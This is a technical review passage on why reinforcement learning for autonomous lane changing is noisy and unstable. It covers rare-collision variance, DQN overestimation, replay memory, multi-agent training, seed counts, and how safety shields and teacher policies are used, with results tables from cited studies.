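A collision penalty large enough to deter rare accidents makes the return extremely variable. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) quantifies this variability for a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, that ends in an accident with probability $p$. An accident gives a return of $-r$, and every other outcome gives a return between −1 and 1.

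If an accident has probability $p$ and penalty $r$, it lowers the expected return by $pr$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $r$ at 1,000, that is only 0.1. If a completed overtake earns 1 and an abandoned one earns −1, a reckless policy can make up for its accidents by completing five more overtakes in every hundred. The penalty reliably outweighs such gains only if $r$ is much larger than $1/p$, here 10,000.

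The variance of the return $R$ is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2$. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the first term, and the mean return lies no further from zero than $pr+(1-p)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\ge\;pr^2-\bigl(pr+(1-p)\bigr)^2\;\approx\;pr^2$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $r$ is 100,000, the bound is 1,000,000 − 121, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1.

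Averaging over $n$ trajectories, or complete drives, reduces the error to about $1{,}000/\sqrt{n}$. A million trajectories contain about 100 accidents and still leave an error of 1, half the difference between a completed and an abandoned overtake. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 100 million trajectories. A small batch of 2,000 trajectories has an 82 percent chance of containing no accident, in which case the average does not include the penalty at all. If the batch contains one accident, the average falls by 50, five times the true effect.

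The truck in the earlier example has the same problem. It needed a penalty of about 126,000 to lower the break-even risk to one collision in 100,000 lane changes. At that risk, the penalty gives the return of each lane change a standard deviation of about 400, compared with a gain of 1.3 from changing lanes.

The usual remedy for noisy policy gradients is a baseline, a typical return $b$ that the algorithm subtracts before it adjusts the action probabilities:

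$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(G_t-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If most drives return about 80, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of almost every action it samples, good or bad. Subtracting 80 leaves only the differences between drives. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline $b$ does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities sum to one. A baseline helps little when accidents are rare. In the example above, the mean return is about −10, and subtracting it only changes the value of an accident from −100,000 to −99,990. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the baseline becomes hard to estimate, since it is an average over the same rare accidents.

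PPO can keep one accident in a misleading batch from wrecking the policy, but it cannot supply information that the batch lacks. It divides each action's new probability by its old one and uses clipping to remove the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used a range of 0.8 to 1.2, so an update gains nothing by raising an action's probability from 0.10 to more than 0.12.

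Collisions become scarcer as training succeeds, leaving fewer examples to learn from. Ye and colleagues trained their policy on mandatory lane changes in dense traffic, with a safety module that replaced some dangerous actions. The collision rate peaked early in training and then fell from 20 to 2 percent. If these are shares of drives, collecting 100 collisions takes about 500 drives at the higher rate and 5,000 at the lower one. It would take about a million drives if only 1 in 10,000 ended in a collision.

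Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target accident probability of one in a billion. A learner would then need a billion trajectories, on average, to experience one accident, so they conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. This estimate applies only if the learner learns just from accidents. Penalties for short gaps provide far more examples, and a simulator can start drives in dangerous situations, but both change the problem that the policy learns to solve.

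### Credit for decisions made seconds earlier

Even without accidents, the return is a poor measure of any single decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a double merge, in which vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side. Preparing and merging take 400 metres, or about 250 decisions at 16 m/s and ten decisions a second. If the merge succeeds, the simplest policy-gradient update makes all 250 actions more likely, including any that nearly made it fail. Only averaging over many drives separates the useful actions from the rest, and the variance of the update grows with the number of decisions.

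A direct remedy is to make decisions less often. At one decision per second, the same manoeuvre requires 25 decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also split the task into a hierarchy of smaller decisions, called an option graph, so that some parts can learn from episodes of two to three seconds.

The discount factor has to match the decision rate. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 24 seconds away keeps 79 percent of its value with one decision per second, but only 9 percent with ten per second. Restoring the 79 percent at the higher rate requires $\gamma=0.999$. A designer can also lower $\gamma$ to reduce variance, since this gives late rewards little weight. *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (Bi, He and Sun, 2024) uses 0.8, so a reward ten decisions ahead counts for 11 percent. This is enough for the policy to avoid an imminent crash, but it can hardly learn to avoid a lane where the car will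 be stuck behind a truck half a minute later.

Actor-critic algorithms, which include most versions of PPO, assign credit step by step. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return $V(s)$ from each state. After every action the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If a lane change puts the vehicle in a worse position than the critic predicted, $\delta_t$ is immediately negative, and the policy can be updated before the drive ends. However, any error in the critic's estimates enters the policy update.

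### Few useful lane changes

A lane change is useful only if there is a slower vehicle ahead and a sufficient gap alongside, so there are none to make on an empty road or in dense traffic. In *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021) trained their policies among 6 to 12 other vehicles but tested them among 4 to 9, because the ego vehicle could hardly change lanes in denser traffic. They also gave the ego vehicle a target speed of 60 km/h among vehicles that preferred 20 to 40 km/h, so that it often had a reason to overtake.

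Too few lane changes during training is a particular problem for PPO and other algorithms that learn only from what the current policy does. Early lane changes mostly fail, so the policy makes them less likely. Once their probability has fallen to 1 in 1,000, a vehicle that decides every second tries one about every 17 minutes and has almost no chance to learn that some gaps are safe. DQN avoids this problem as long as $\epsilon$ stays above zero, but the vehicle then makes some lane changes at random. Ye and colleagues gave PPO milder protection by adding a term to the objective that favours evenly spread action probabilities.

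*LA-RL* (2025) tested several algorithms on 60-second drives on a three-lane road and reports a result consistent with the trap. A PPO policy with an attention network, which weights the surrounding vehicles by importance, succeeded in 94 percent of drives in light traffic. It almost never changed lanes and mostly followed the car ahead. In medium and dense traffic, no baseline in the same group succeeded in more than 24 percent of drives.

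### Overestimated values and moving targets

DQN adds its own error because it tends to overestimate Q-values. It trains each Q-value towards a better-informed estimate, called the target. The target includes the highest Q-value in the next state, and taking this maximum favours overestimated actions. Suppose five actions are equally good and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 1.16 on average. The next target includes this excess and adds its own. If errors of that size kept entering at every step, the bias at $\gamma=0.99$ would grow to about 115, more than the truck's return of 80. Real errors are neither independent nor permanent, but the example shows how small errors can add up to a large bias.

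Double DQN, the variant that Hoel and colleagues used, picks the action with the current network, whose weights are $\theta$, and takes its value from an older copy with weights $\theta^-$. The target $y$ becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\bigr)$$

In double DQN, an action that one network overestimates by chance may get a more realistic value from the other. The two networks share a history, so their errors are partly the same and some bias remains. Bi and colleagues found that double DQN raised the mean episode length in medium traffic from 22.2 to 29.9 seconds out of a possible 40, where longer episodes mean later or fewer crashes. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a much smaller effect on another lane-change task, where the collision rate fell from 16.7 to 16.0 percent.

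The target also moves during training. Two states one second apart look much alike to the network, so raising the Q-value of the first tends to raise that of the second. This raises the target for the first again, and both estimates can keep rising. DQN interrupts this loop by computing its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, whose weights stay fixed for a while. *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2019) replaces this copy every 1,000 steps and combines it with replay memory. The paper shows one training curve for lane changing and one for merging. Both settle, but one curve per task is not enough to tell whether another run would also settle.

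Fixed targets slow learning down. Each time the target network is replaced, information about a reward travels back one more decision. With a replacement every 1,000 steps, a consequence 24 decisions later takes about 24,000 steps to reach the decision that caused it. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this interval for a highway DQN trained for 20,000 or 50,000 steps. The shorter run allowed about 20 replacements, so its Q-values could hardly have reflected rewards more than about 20 decisions ahead.

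In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) measured how strongly errors in the target destabilize training. Their task was crossing an intersection, not changing lanes. The ego vehicle controlled only its acceleration, and four other vehicles drove at constant speeds. They trained each of four algorithms with five random seeds, for 2.5 million updates each. They then measured the drop from the best average return during training to the average at the end, divided by the size of a near-optimal return.

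| Algorithm | Source of the target | Drop, mean ± SD | Experiences to best policy | Collisions in 20,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | Simulated drives | 0.4% ± 0.1 | 36 billion | 1 |
| FVI | Network estimate | 36% ± 17 | 446 million | 20 |
| DQN | Network estimate | 11% ± 1 | 154 million | 79 |
| D-DDPG | Network estimate | 95% ± 50 | 55 million | 26 |

Rollout classification policy iteration (RCPI) tries every action in a model of the traffic and simulates the rest of the drive, so no estimation error enters its targets. Its performance hardly declined, but it needed more than 200 times as many experiences as DQN. Fitted value iteration (FVI) also uses a model, but it looks only one step ahead and estimates the rest with a network. Xie and Liu suggest that the two networks in D-DDPG, an actor-critic method, reinforce each other's errors because the actor moves towards an action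 that the critic overestimates, and the critic then trains on that action.

DQN was the more stable of the two model-free algorithms, yet it had the most collisions of all four algorithms. D-DDPG achieved higher average returns than FVI but collided slightly more often. Collisions were too rare to affect the average returns much, so a designer who picks the policy with the best return may miss the safer one.

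### Collisions in the replay memory

The replay memory stores each collision as a single step among many uneventful ones. If a drive lasts 40 decisions and 2 percent of drives end in a collision, one stored step in 2,000 is a collision. The memory used by Bi and colleagues, with room for 15,000 steps, would hold seven or eight collisions. Each update uses 32 random samples, so about one update in 63 would include a collision. If the collision rate fell to 1 in 10,000 drives, the memory would usually contain none, because new steps overwrite old ones. The network could then gradually lose what it had learned from collisions about which gaps to avoid.

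Prioritized replay samples a step more often if the network's estimate for it was far from the target. An unexpected collision produces a large error, so the algorithm revisits it frequently. Its priority falls once the network has fitted that crash, even if the network still misjudges similar situations. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) tested the method on a simulated roundabout, where the policy controlled lane changes and speed. The policy still crashed often, possibly because the method did not supply enough crashes to learn from.

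Another option is to store collisions separately. *ECSAS* (2022) divides the memory into episodes with a collision and episodes without. Its learner controls another road user and finds difficult test scenarios by trying to cause collisions, but the same division would work for an ego vehicle. Drawing a fixed share of samples from each part guarantees that every update includes collisions.

Oversampling distorts the estimated risk unless the algorithm corrects for it. Suppose a lane change leads to a collision once in 100 attempts, and the algorithm draws collisions 25 times as often as other outcomes. The network then learns from data in which about 20 percent of these lane changes end in a collision, so it may reject a manoeuvre that is only somewhat risky. Standard prioritized replay reduces this distortion by giving frequently drawn steps less weight in the update.

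### Drivers with hidden intentions

More data does not help if the state omits information that determines the outcome. Suppose the driver behind in the target lane yields in 90 of 100 situations that look identical to the agent, and closes the gap in the other 10. If the return is 80 when the driver yields and −10 when the driver closes the gap, the correct Q-value is 71 and the returns have a standard deviation of 27. More training can make the estimate of 71 more precise, but the policy must still treat both kinds of driver alike.

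*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested conventional reinforcement learning in two-lane traffic. Collisions ended 14.5 percent of training epochs and 3.46 percent of trials after the policy had converged. Each collision forced the simulation to restart, which made training less stable. The study attributes most of the collisions to the vehicle's inability to estimate other drivers' intentions. In some cases, another vehicle cut in too late for the ego vehicle to react.

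Predicting what other drivers will do can supply part of the missing information. In *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025), a plain PPO policy collided in 50.0 percent of tests. Adding predicted trajectories to its inputs reduced this to 22.7 percent, and adding an image as well brought it to 10.5 percent. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* gave a DQN an estimate of whether other drivers would yield, and the collision rate fell from 16.7 to 7.5 percent.

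These improvements are larger than the differences between standard algorithms in the same two studies. A2C (advantage actor-critic), DQN and PPO had success rates of 47.8, 46.5 and 47.6 percent in the hybrid-input study. Probably none of the three could have done much better with the plain inputs. Hidden intentions also explain why Hoel and colleagues needed only the latest observation for their truck. The cars in their simulation had few hidden intentions because they never changed lanes and all followed the same rule for speed.

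### Several vehicles learning at once

If other vehicles learn too, their behaviour changes during training. Each vehicle treats the others as part of its environment, so the environment is non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state can have different consequences later in training. For example, a gap that was safe while the vehicle behind yielded may become dangerous once that vehicle has learned to accelerate. The replay memory makes this worse because it contains steps recorded with earlier versions of the other vehicles' policies.

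Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dealt with the problem by dividing the vehicles into two groups and training one while keeping the other's policy fixed. When learning had converged, they swapped the groups' roles, and they repeated this for ten rounds. Traffic is stationary within each round, but the policies are not guaranteed to converge across rounds, since each group may keep adapting to the other's latest policy. The researchers describe their experiment as a demonstration and report no comparison with simultaneous learning.

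Bi and colleagues let the learning vehicles coordinate. They share one Q-network, which rates each vehicle's actions from that vehicle's own observations, and a global network evaluates combinations of their actions. In medium traffic, with 3 learning vehicles and 15 others, removing the global decision cut the mean episode length from 35.1 to 26.8 seconds. Leaving every decision to the global network was worse still, at 21.0 seconds. One difficulty is the number of combinations, since with five actions each, three vehicles have 125 joint actions and five have 3,125. The researchers trained each variant five times but don't report how much the final results varied between runs.

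In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng and Gu (2024) trained two vehicles to merge, one of which chose its action by anticipating the other's response. Their method had no collisions after convergence. Bi-AC, a baseline that anticipates responses in the same way, still collided about 10 percent of the time, so the difference probably comes from the cost limit that Zheng and Gu added.

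### Noisy learning curves and repeated lane switching

A noisy learning curve and a policy that keeps switching lanes are separate problems. The curve shows how successive versions of a policy perform, and its fluctuations may come from random traffic in each evaluation as well as from changes in the policy. Repeated switching occurs within a single drive under a fixed policy, so it can persist even when the curve is flat.

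Repeated lane switching arises when two lanes are almost equally good. On an empty road, the Q-values might be 80.00 for staying and 80.01 for moving left. After the move, a slight error in the new state's Q-values can favour the right lane, and the vehicle moves back. More training may not help, because both choices yield about the same reward. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, endless switching between empty lanes also kept the policy from converging.

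A fixed penalty per lane change breaks the tie in favour of staying in the current lane. That study and Bi and colleagues both used a bonus for the rightmost lane, which also breaks the tie. Either term has to be smaller than the benefit of a useful overtake, or the policy will stop overtaking.

The number of lane changes per drive roughly measures steadiness. Anvar and colleagues tested their highway DQN in 100 episodes after each training length. The speed score runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s.

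| Road | Training steps | Collision-free | Lane changes per episode | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20,000 | 63% | 9.01 | 0.83 |
| Highway | 50,000 | 89% | 4.47 | 0.68 |
| Merge | 20,000 | 62% | 2.76 | 0.77 |
| Merge | 50,000 | 73% | 1.07 | 0.74 |

Longer training halved the number of highway lane changes and made the policy safer but slower. The count does not distinguish overtaking from pointless switching, so some of the lost lane changes may have been useful. A better measure would be the share of lane changes that the vehicle reverses within a few seconds. All results come from one random seed (42), so they describe one policy at each training length rather than the usual effect of longer training.

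### D3QN, A2C and PPO on the same task

The 2021 benchmark by Wang, Zhang and Zhao compares three learning algorithms with MOBIL on a three-lane highway in the driving simulator CARLA. One of them, D3QN, is a double DQN with a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action in that state. The learned policies chose to move left, move right or stay in the lane based on a small overhead image of the traffic, while MOBIL received exact positions and speeds. The tests used random traffic and 422 fixed scenarios.

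| Measure | MOBIL | D3QN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic: collision-free | 96.0% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Random traffic: mean speed, km/h | 42.0 | 38.1 | 28.5 | 42.2 |
| Random traffic: lane changes per drive | 1.45 | 2.07 | 0.02 | 2.15 |
| Fixed scenarios: collision-free | 99.5% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 99.3% |
| Fixed scenarios: lane change completed | 96.4% | 95.7% | 14.0% | 97.2% |

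PPO did about as well as MOBIL despite having poorer information. A2C hardly ever changed lanes, but its learning curve ended at a similar level to those of PPO and D3QN, so the curves did not show that it had failed to learn the task. D3QN did well in random traffic but collided in all 30 variants of one fixed scenario, which accounts for most of its 40 collisions.

The reward may have contributed to A2C's behaviour. A lane change carried a penalty of 1 and earned no speed reward for that decision. Moving from 30 to 60 km/h raised the speed reward by 0.1 per decision, so it took 11 decisions at the higher speed to make up for a lane change. The added penalty for a collision was also only 1.

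Wang and colleagues report a single value for each result and don't give the number of training runs or the spread. They also restricted the policies' behaviour with basic rules during testing. PPO's lead over D3QN in the fixed scenarios is large, but with a different random seed, D3QN might have learned to handle the scenario it failed.

Other studies rank the algorithms differently. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), PPO reached its goal in fewer than 1 percent of drives and DQN in fewer than 45 percent, and the researchers continued with A2C. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, A2C had the highest collision rate of five methods, at 21.0 percent. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) found that a dueling DQN converged fastest but had the highest safety cost. These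 studies use different roads, inputs and rewards, and the researchers probably put different amounts of effort into tuning each algorithm, so the results do not support a general ranking.

### How many training runs are enough

With few seeds, even a large difference between two algorithms can be due to chance. If results are roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean extends 9 standard deviations to either side with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in constrained reinforcement learning with simulated robots. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose ten for most experiments.

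Lane-change studies often don't report how much results vary between training runs. Ye and colleagues do not state how many times they trained their PPO policy. Bi and colleagues show the range over five runs for some learning curves, but not for their main comparison of DQN, double DQN and D3QN. In Xie and Liu's results, the drop in return after the best policy had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across DQN runs and 50 across D-DDPG runs. A single run would therefore have given a fair picture of DQN's stability but could have been badly misleading for D-DDPG.

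Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated five training runs on a simulated racing task. Returns differed by as much as 47 percent between a run and its repeat, and in four of the five pairs the safety cost differed more than twofold in at least one epoch. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, repeating a run changed the results about as much as changing the seed. For reproducing its results, the paper recommends comparing averages over seeds and their intervals instead of individual training runs.

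## Dividing the task and learning from a teacher

Rare accidents and long chains of decisions make the return noisy. Designers can reduce the noise by giving the learner a smaller problem. They can leave part of the driving to conventional software or split one long decision into several short ones. They can also add a teacher, a policy that already drives acceptably and supplies examples, advice or corrections.

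### Desires and hard constraints

Because of the variance problem, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided the driving policy into a part that learns and a part that does not:

$$\pi_\theta=\pi^{(T)}\circ\pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

The network $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$ maps the traffic situation to a set of "desires", and the planner $\pi^{(T)}$ turns them into a path. In the double merge, the desires are a target speed, a lateral position and a label for every nearby vehicle. The lateral position is the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes. The label determines whether the ego vehicle gives way to the other vehicle, goes first, or stays clear of its path.

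The planner compares paths of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and each desire adds a cost. For a vehicle labelled "give way", the cost is zero if the ego vehicle reaches the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle, and 0.3 if it arrives only 0.2 seconds after. The planner picks the lowest-cost path that meets the hard constraints. These forbid leaving the road or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time, so a bad desire should lead to awkward driving rather than a crash.

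This protection depends on correct predictions and at least one permitted path. The horizon is also only one second, while a car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. A path can therefore satisfy the constraints for its whole length and still end where a collision is unavoidable. To prevent this, the constraints would also have to leave enough room to stop.

### The option graph

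With eight vehicles nearby, the seven lateral positions and three possible labels per vehicle give 45,927 combinations, before counting speeds. The option graph splits this choice into a series of smaller ones. It first separates preparing for the merge from merging. The next node selects between changing lanes and staying. For a lane change, another node selects "go", "stay" or "push" (moving onto the lane line to claim space). Further nodes determine whether to accelerate, then label the vehicles one by one.

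Once the graph has selected a lane change and "go", the labelling policy can train on its own, with a separate reward, in episodes of two to three seconds. But someone has to design the graph and these intermediate rewards, and the labelling policy cannot learn about consequences that appear later.

The researchers used proprietary software and data for their double-merge experiment. They published videos but no success rate, collision count or comparison with an undivided policy, so the experiment does not show how much either division helps.

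An option is a manoeuvre with its own controller, a set of states in which it may start, and a condition for ending. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, built safety and comfort limits into such manoeuvres for highway driving. Their best policies selected speed and lane manoeuvres separately, so a short acceleration could end while a lane change continued. These policies outperformed policies that chose plain actions. The learning algorithm updates its estimates at every step of a manoeuvre, not only at the end.

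Fixed manoeuvres can make a policy less able to react to sudden events. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* excluded scenarios that left less than 6.5 seconds for a required lane change, because the low-level controller needed that time. Its results therefore don't cover more urgent lane changes.

### A reward machine and eleven DQNs

Yan and colleagues divide highway driving by situation and by available action. Their system relies on the safe distance, the gap at which a following vehicle can still avoid a collision if the one ahead brakes fully.

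A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines the reward from the current stage of a task. This one has four states, for keeping or changing lanes with or without the required safe distances. Keeping the lane requires a safe distance to the leader, and changing lanes requires one to all four neighbours. The reward is zero in the unsafe states, and in the safe states it is the ego vehicle's speed divided by a desired speed. The desired speed is normally the limit of 10 m/s, but it drops to the leader's speed if the leader is near and any of the four gaps is too short. Following a leader at 5 m/s therefore earns 1 per step when the other lane is blocked and 0.5 when all gaps are safe. This encourages the policy to overtake when there is room, with little incentive to force its way into a blocked lane.

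The system treats left and right lane changes as one action, so it has four actions in total. One DQN can choose any of the four, four DQNs lack one action each, and six lack two each. A fixed gating rule checks the first DQN's choice against a table of safe actions. If that choice fails, the DQN that lacks the rejected action chooses next. If the second choice fails, the DQN that lacks both rejected actions chooses. If the third choice also fails, the vehicle takes the remaining action. When all four gaps are too short, the table permits only keeping speed, which nobody has proved to be collision-free.

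Yan and colleagues argue that each DQN converges, as Q-learning does, if it has enough data, but the classical proofs cover tables of Q-values, not neural networks. The two-action DQNs may learn slowly because they receive data only after two choices have failed.

Training in CARLA lasted 500,000 steps, or about 17 hours of driving. Surrounding vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle could reach only 10 m/s (36 km/h), so the tests resemble congestion more than free-flowing highway traffic. For comparison, ten people drove in a virtual-reality simulator with a moving platform. Their safety varied with traffic density, while the learned system stayed nearly collision-free at all six densities.

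The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision. In adversarial traffic, nearby vehicles sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. "IDM takeover" lets the Intelligent Driver Model override unsafe actions. "Q-order check" tries actions from the highest Q-value down until it finds a safe one. The mappings merge the lane-change actions and convert wider roads and ramps into two-lane problems.

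| Scenario | Plain DQN | Lagrangian DQN | IDM takeover | Q-order check | Q-order check with mappings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 48.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 78.1% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 85.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
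| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

In normal traffic, the much simpler Q-order check was practically as safe as the full system. But the full system completed the task of taking the exit more often, in 80.2 percent of episodes, compared with 42.3 percent for the Q-order check and 50.2 percent with mappings.

The ablations removed one component at a time in adversarial two-lane traffic. The collision-free share fell from 92.9 percent to 37.7 percent without the mappings, 38.8 percent without the gated DQNs and 87.1 percent without the reward machine. The drop to 38.8 percent probably overstates the benefit of having eleven networks, since removing them seems to have removed the safety check as well. The Q-order check with mappings reached 87.5 percent using only one network.

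The full system still collided in 7.1 percent of adversarial two-lane episodes and 13.4 percent of adversarial multi-lane episodes. The safe distance accounts for braking by the vehicle ahead, but not for a neighbouring vehicle that suddenly cuts in. Yan and colleagues report no collisions during training in the adversarial two-lane scenario and do not explain why the finished policy did worse.

### Demonstrations and borrowed actions

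The simplest teacher is a set of recorded drives. Supervised learning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, and reinforcement learning then improves it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues initialized their networks this way, but they warn that small copying errors can accumulate. If the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the policy faces states missing from the recordings, where its next error may be larger. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) adds that demonstrations seldom show recovery from danger and that exploration during the later reinforcement learning remains unsafe.

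A teacher that acts during training can demonstrate recovery, but the data then no longer come from the learner's policy. This is a problem for PPO, whose updates rely on actions chosen by the current policy or a very recent version of it. Suppose that in some situation the learner would brake 5 percent of the time and the teacher 90 percent. Under the teacher's control, braking appears 18 times as often as it would under the learner's policy. Weighting each braking sample by 0.05/0.90 corrects the average. But an action that the learner would choose 50 percent of the time and the teacher 1 percent needs a weight of 50, so a few samples can dominate the update.

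Off-policy algorithms such as DQN avoid much of this difficulty because they estimate the value of whatever action the vehicle took. They can also reuse the teacher's steps from replay memory. However, they still get no direct evidence about actions the teacher prevented.

### A safe initial policy

Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a cautious policy as a reference that the learner may leave only when there is room. In a critical state, the learner must follow the safe policy. In a fully safe state, it may choose any action. In between, the permitted deviation $\rho$ grows with the gap $d$ to the vehicle ahead:

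$$\rho=a_n\,\frac{d-d_{\text{critical}}}{d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{critical}}}$$

where $a_n$ is the deviation that permits every action. The critical gap leaves just enough room for full braking, and the safe gap leaves enough even after 1.5 seconds of full acceleration. With Zoon's settings, including a 10-metre buffer, these gaps are about 16 and 42 metres at 10 m/s. At 29 metres, the learner has about half its freedom.

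The safe policy need not be efficient, but it must find a safe action whenever one exists. Zoon used the IDM with a desired time gap of four seconds. The DQN had no collisions in training or testing and drove about as efficiently as an unprotected one, or better. However, both test scenarios had a single lane. The method does not extend easily to lane changes because it requires each dimension of the action to affect safety independently, and the safety of steering into a gap depends on speed.

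Zoon also addressed the DQN's lack of data on actions that the safety filter blocks. When the filter overrules an action, the algorithm stores a fabricated experience in which that action ended the episode with the collision penalty. The DQN then learns to stop proposing such actions, but it may also learn to avoid harmless ones if the filter is too strict.

### Imperfect and mismatched teachers

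The rule for intervention determines whether the learner can surpass its teacher. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) analyses a teacher that steps in whenever the learner acts differently. The performance of their combined behaviour then has an upper limit that depends on the teacher's return, so a mediocre teacher holds the learner back. The paper proposes intervening only if the teacher's expected return is better by a set margin. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates the decision to intervene from the decision to learn from the expert. The expert takes over when predicted danger, called "fear", exceeds an adaptive threshold, but its influence on learning grows only where its action has a higher estimated value than the learner's. Both methods need good value estimates, which are hard to obtain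 early in training.

A teacher can also be competent at a different task from the one being learned. The IDM, for example, has no rule for merging. In tests by Yan and colleagues, merging with IDM takeover was collision-free in only 48.2 percent of episodes, compared with 97.3 percent for a plain DQN. This mismatch may not fully explain the gap, since the takeover method did better than the plain DQN in adversarial merging.

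### Transfer with a regulated teacher

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, applied intervention to lane changing. Their teacher learned in a simpler highway simulation and was rewarded only for the distance it moved at each step. The student then had to reach the rightmost lane and keep driving among vehicles controlled by IDM and MOBIL. Both used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied actions.

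The safety cost depends on time headway. It is zero at 1.2 seconds or more and rises towards 1 as the gap closes. At 22 m/s, a gap of 13.2 metres costs 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After each epoch of 4,000 steps, the algorithm adjusts the threshold:

$$\tau\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\left(\tau+\kappa\,(r^*-\hat r),\,0,\,\tau_{\max}\right)$$

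Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control and $r^*$ is the reference share. With $\kappa=0.5$ and the best-performing $r^*$ of 0.05, a recent share of 25 percent lowers $\tau$ by 0.1, and a share of 1 percent raises it by 0.02. A lower threshold makes the teacher intervene more often, which can lower the threshold again. The student regains control only as it learns to keep larger gaps. The teacher also responds only after a gap becomes too short, so it cannot prevent every dangerous action.

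The teacher influences the student's value estimates too. The target for the Q-value becomes

$$Q^{\text{tar}}(s,a)=r+\beta\log\pi^T(a\mid s)+\gamma V_{\text{next}}(s')$$

where $\pi^T(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the teacher would take the action and $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the safety cost. At $\beta=0.1$, an action that the teacher would take half the time loses 0.07, and one it would take 1 percent of the time loses 0.46. As the student meets its cost limit, $\beta$ falls and the teacher's preferences matter less.

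Finally, the algorithm weights each of the teacher's steps by the student's probability of taking that action divided by the teacher's, limited to fixed bounds. Steps that the student would rarely take count for less. This weighting stabilises learning, but the bounds prevent it from fully correcting the mismatch between student and teacher.

Huang and colleagues compared five methods, each trained for 500,000 steps in the new environment. Fine-tuning continues training the teacher's network. Expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO) relies on expert intervention. The last column comes from a replay of vehicle trajectories recorded on US Highway 101.

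| Method | Crashes in light / medium / dense traffic | Mean speed, m/s | Crashes in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated teacher | 1% / 1% / 2% | 21.69 | 9% |
| EGPO | 1% / 3% / 4% | 20.86 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning | 2% / 3% / 5% | 20.25 | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% / 5% / 6% | 20.29 | 15% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 6% / 8% / 9% | 20.86 | 39% |

The method's average crash rate was 1.3 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for PPO-Lagrangian, a reduction of 75 percent. Its speed was 6.9 percent higher, a difference of 1.4 m/s, or 5 km/h. Its crash rate was also half that of EGPO. The researchers tested 100 drives per random seed but do not state the number of seeds, so small differences such as 1 versus 3 percent may be due to chance.

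In the replay, the advantage over fine-tuning shrank to one percentage point. Recorded vehicles do not react, so some of the crashes may involve a following vehicle that would have braked in reality, but a 9 percent crash rate is still far from safe.

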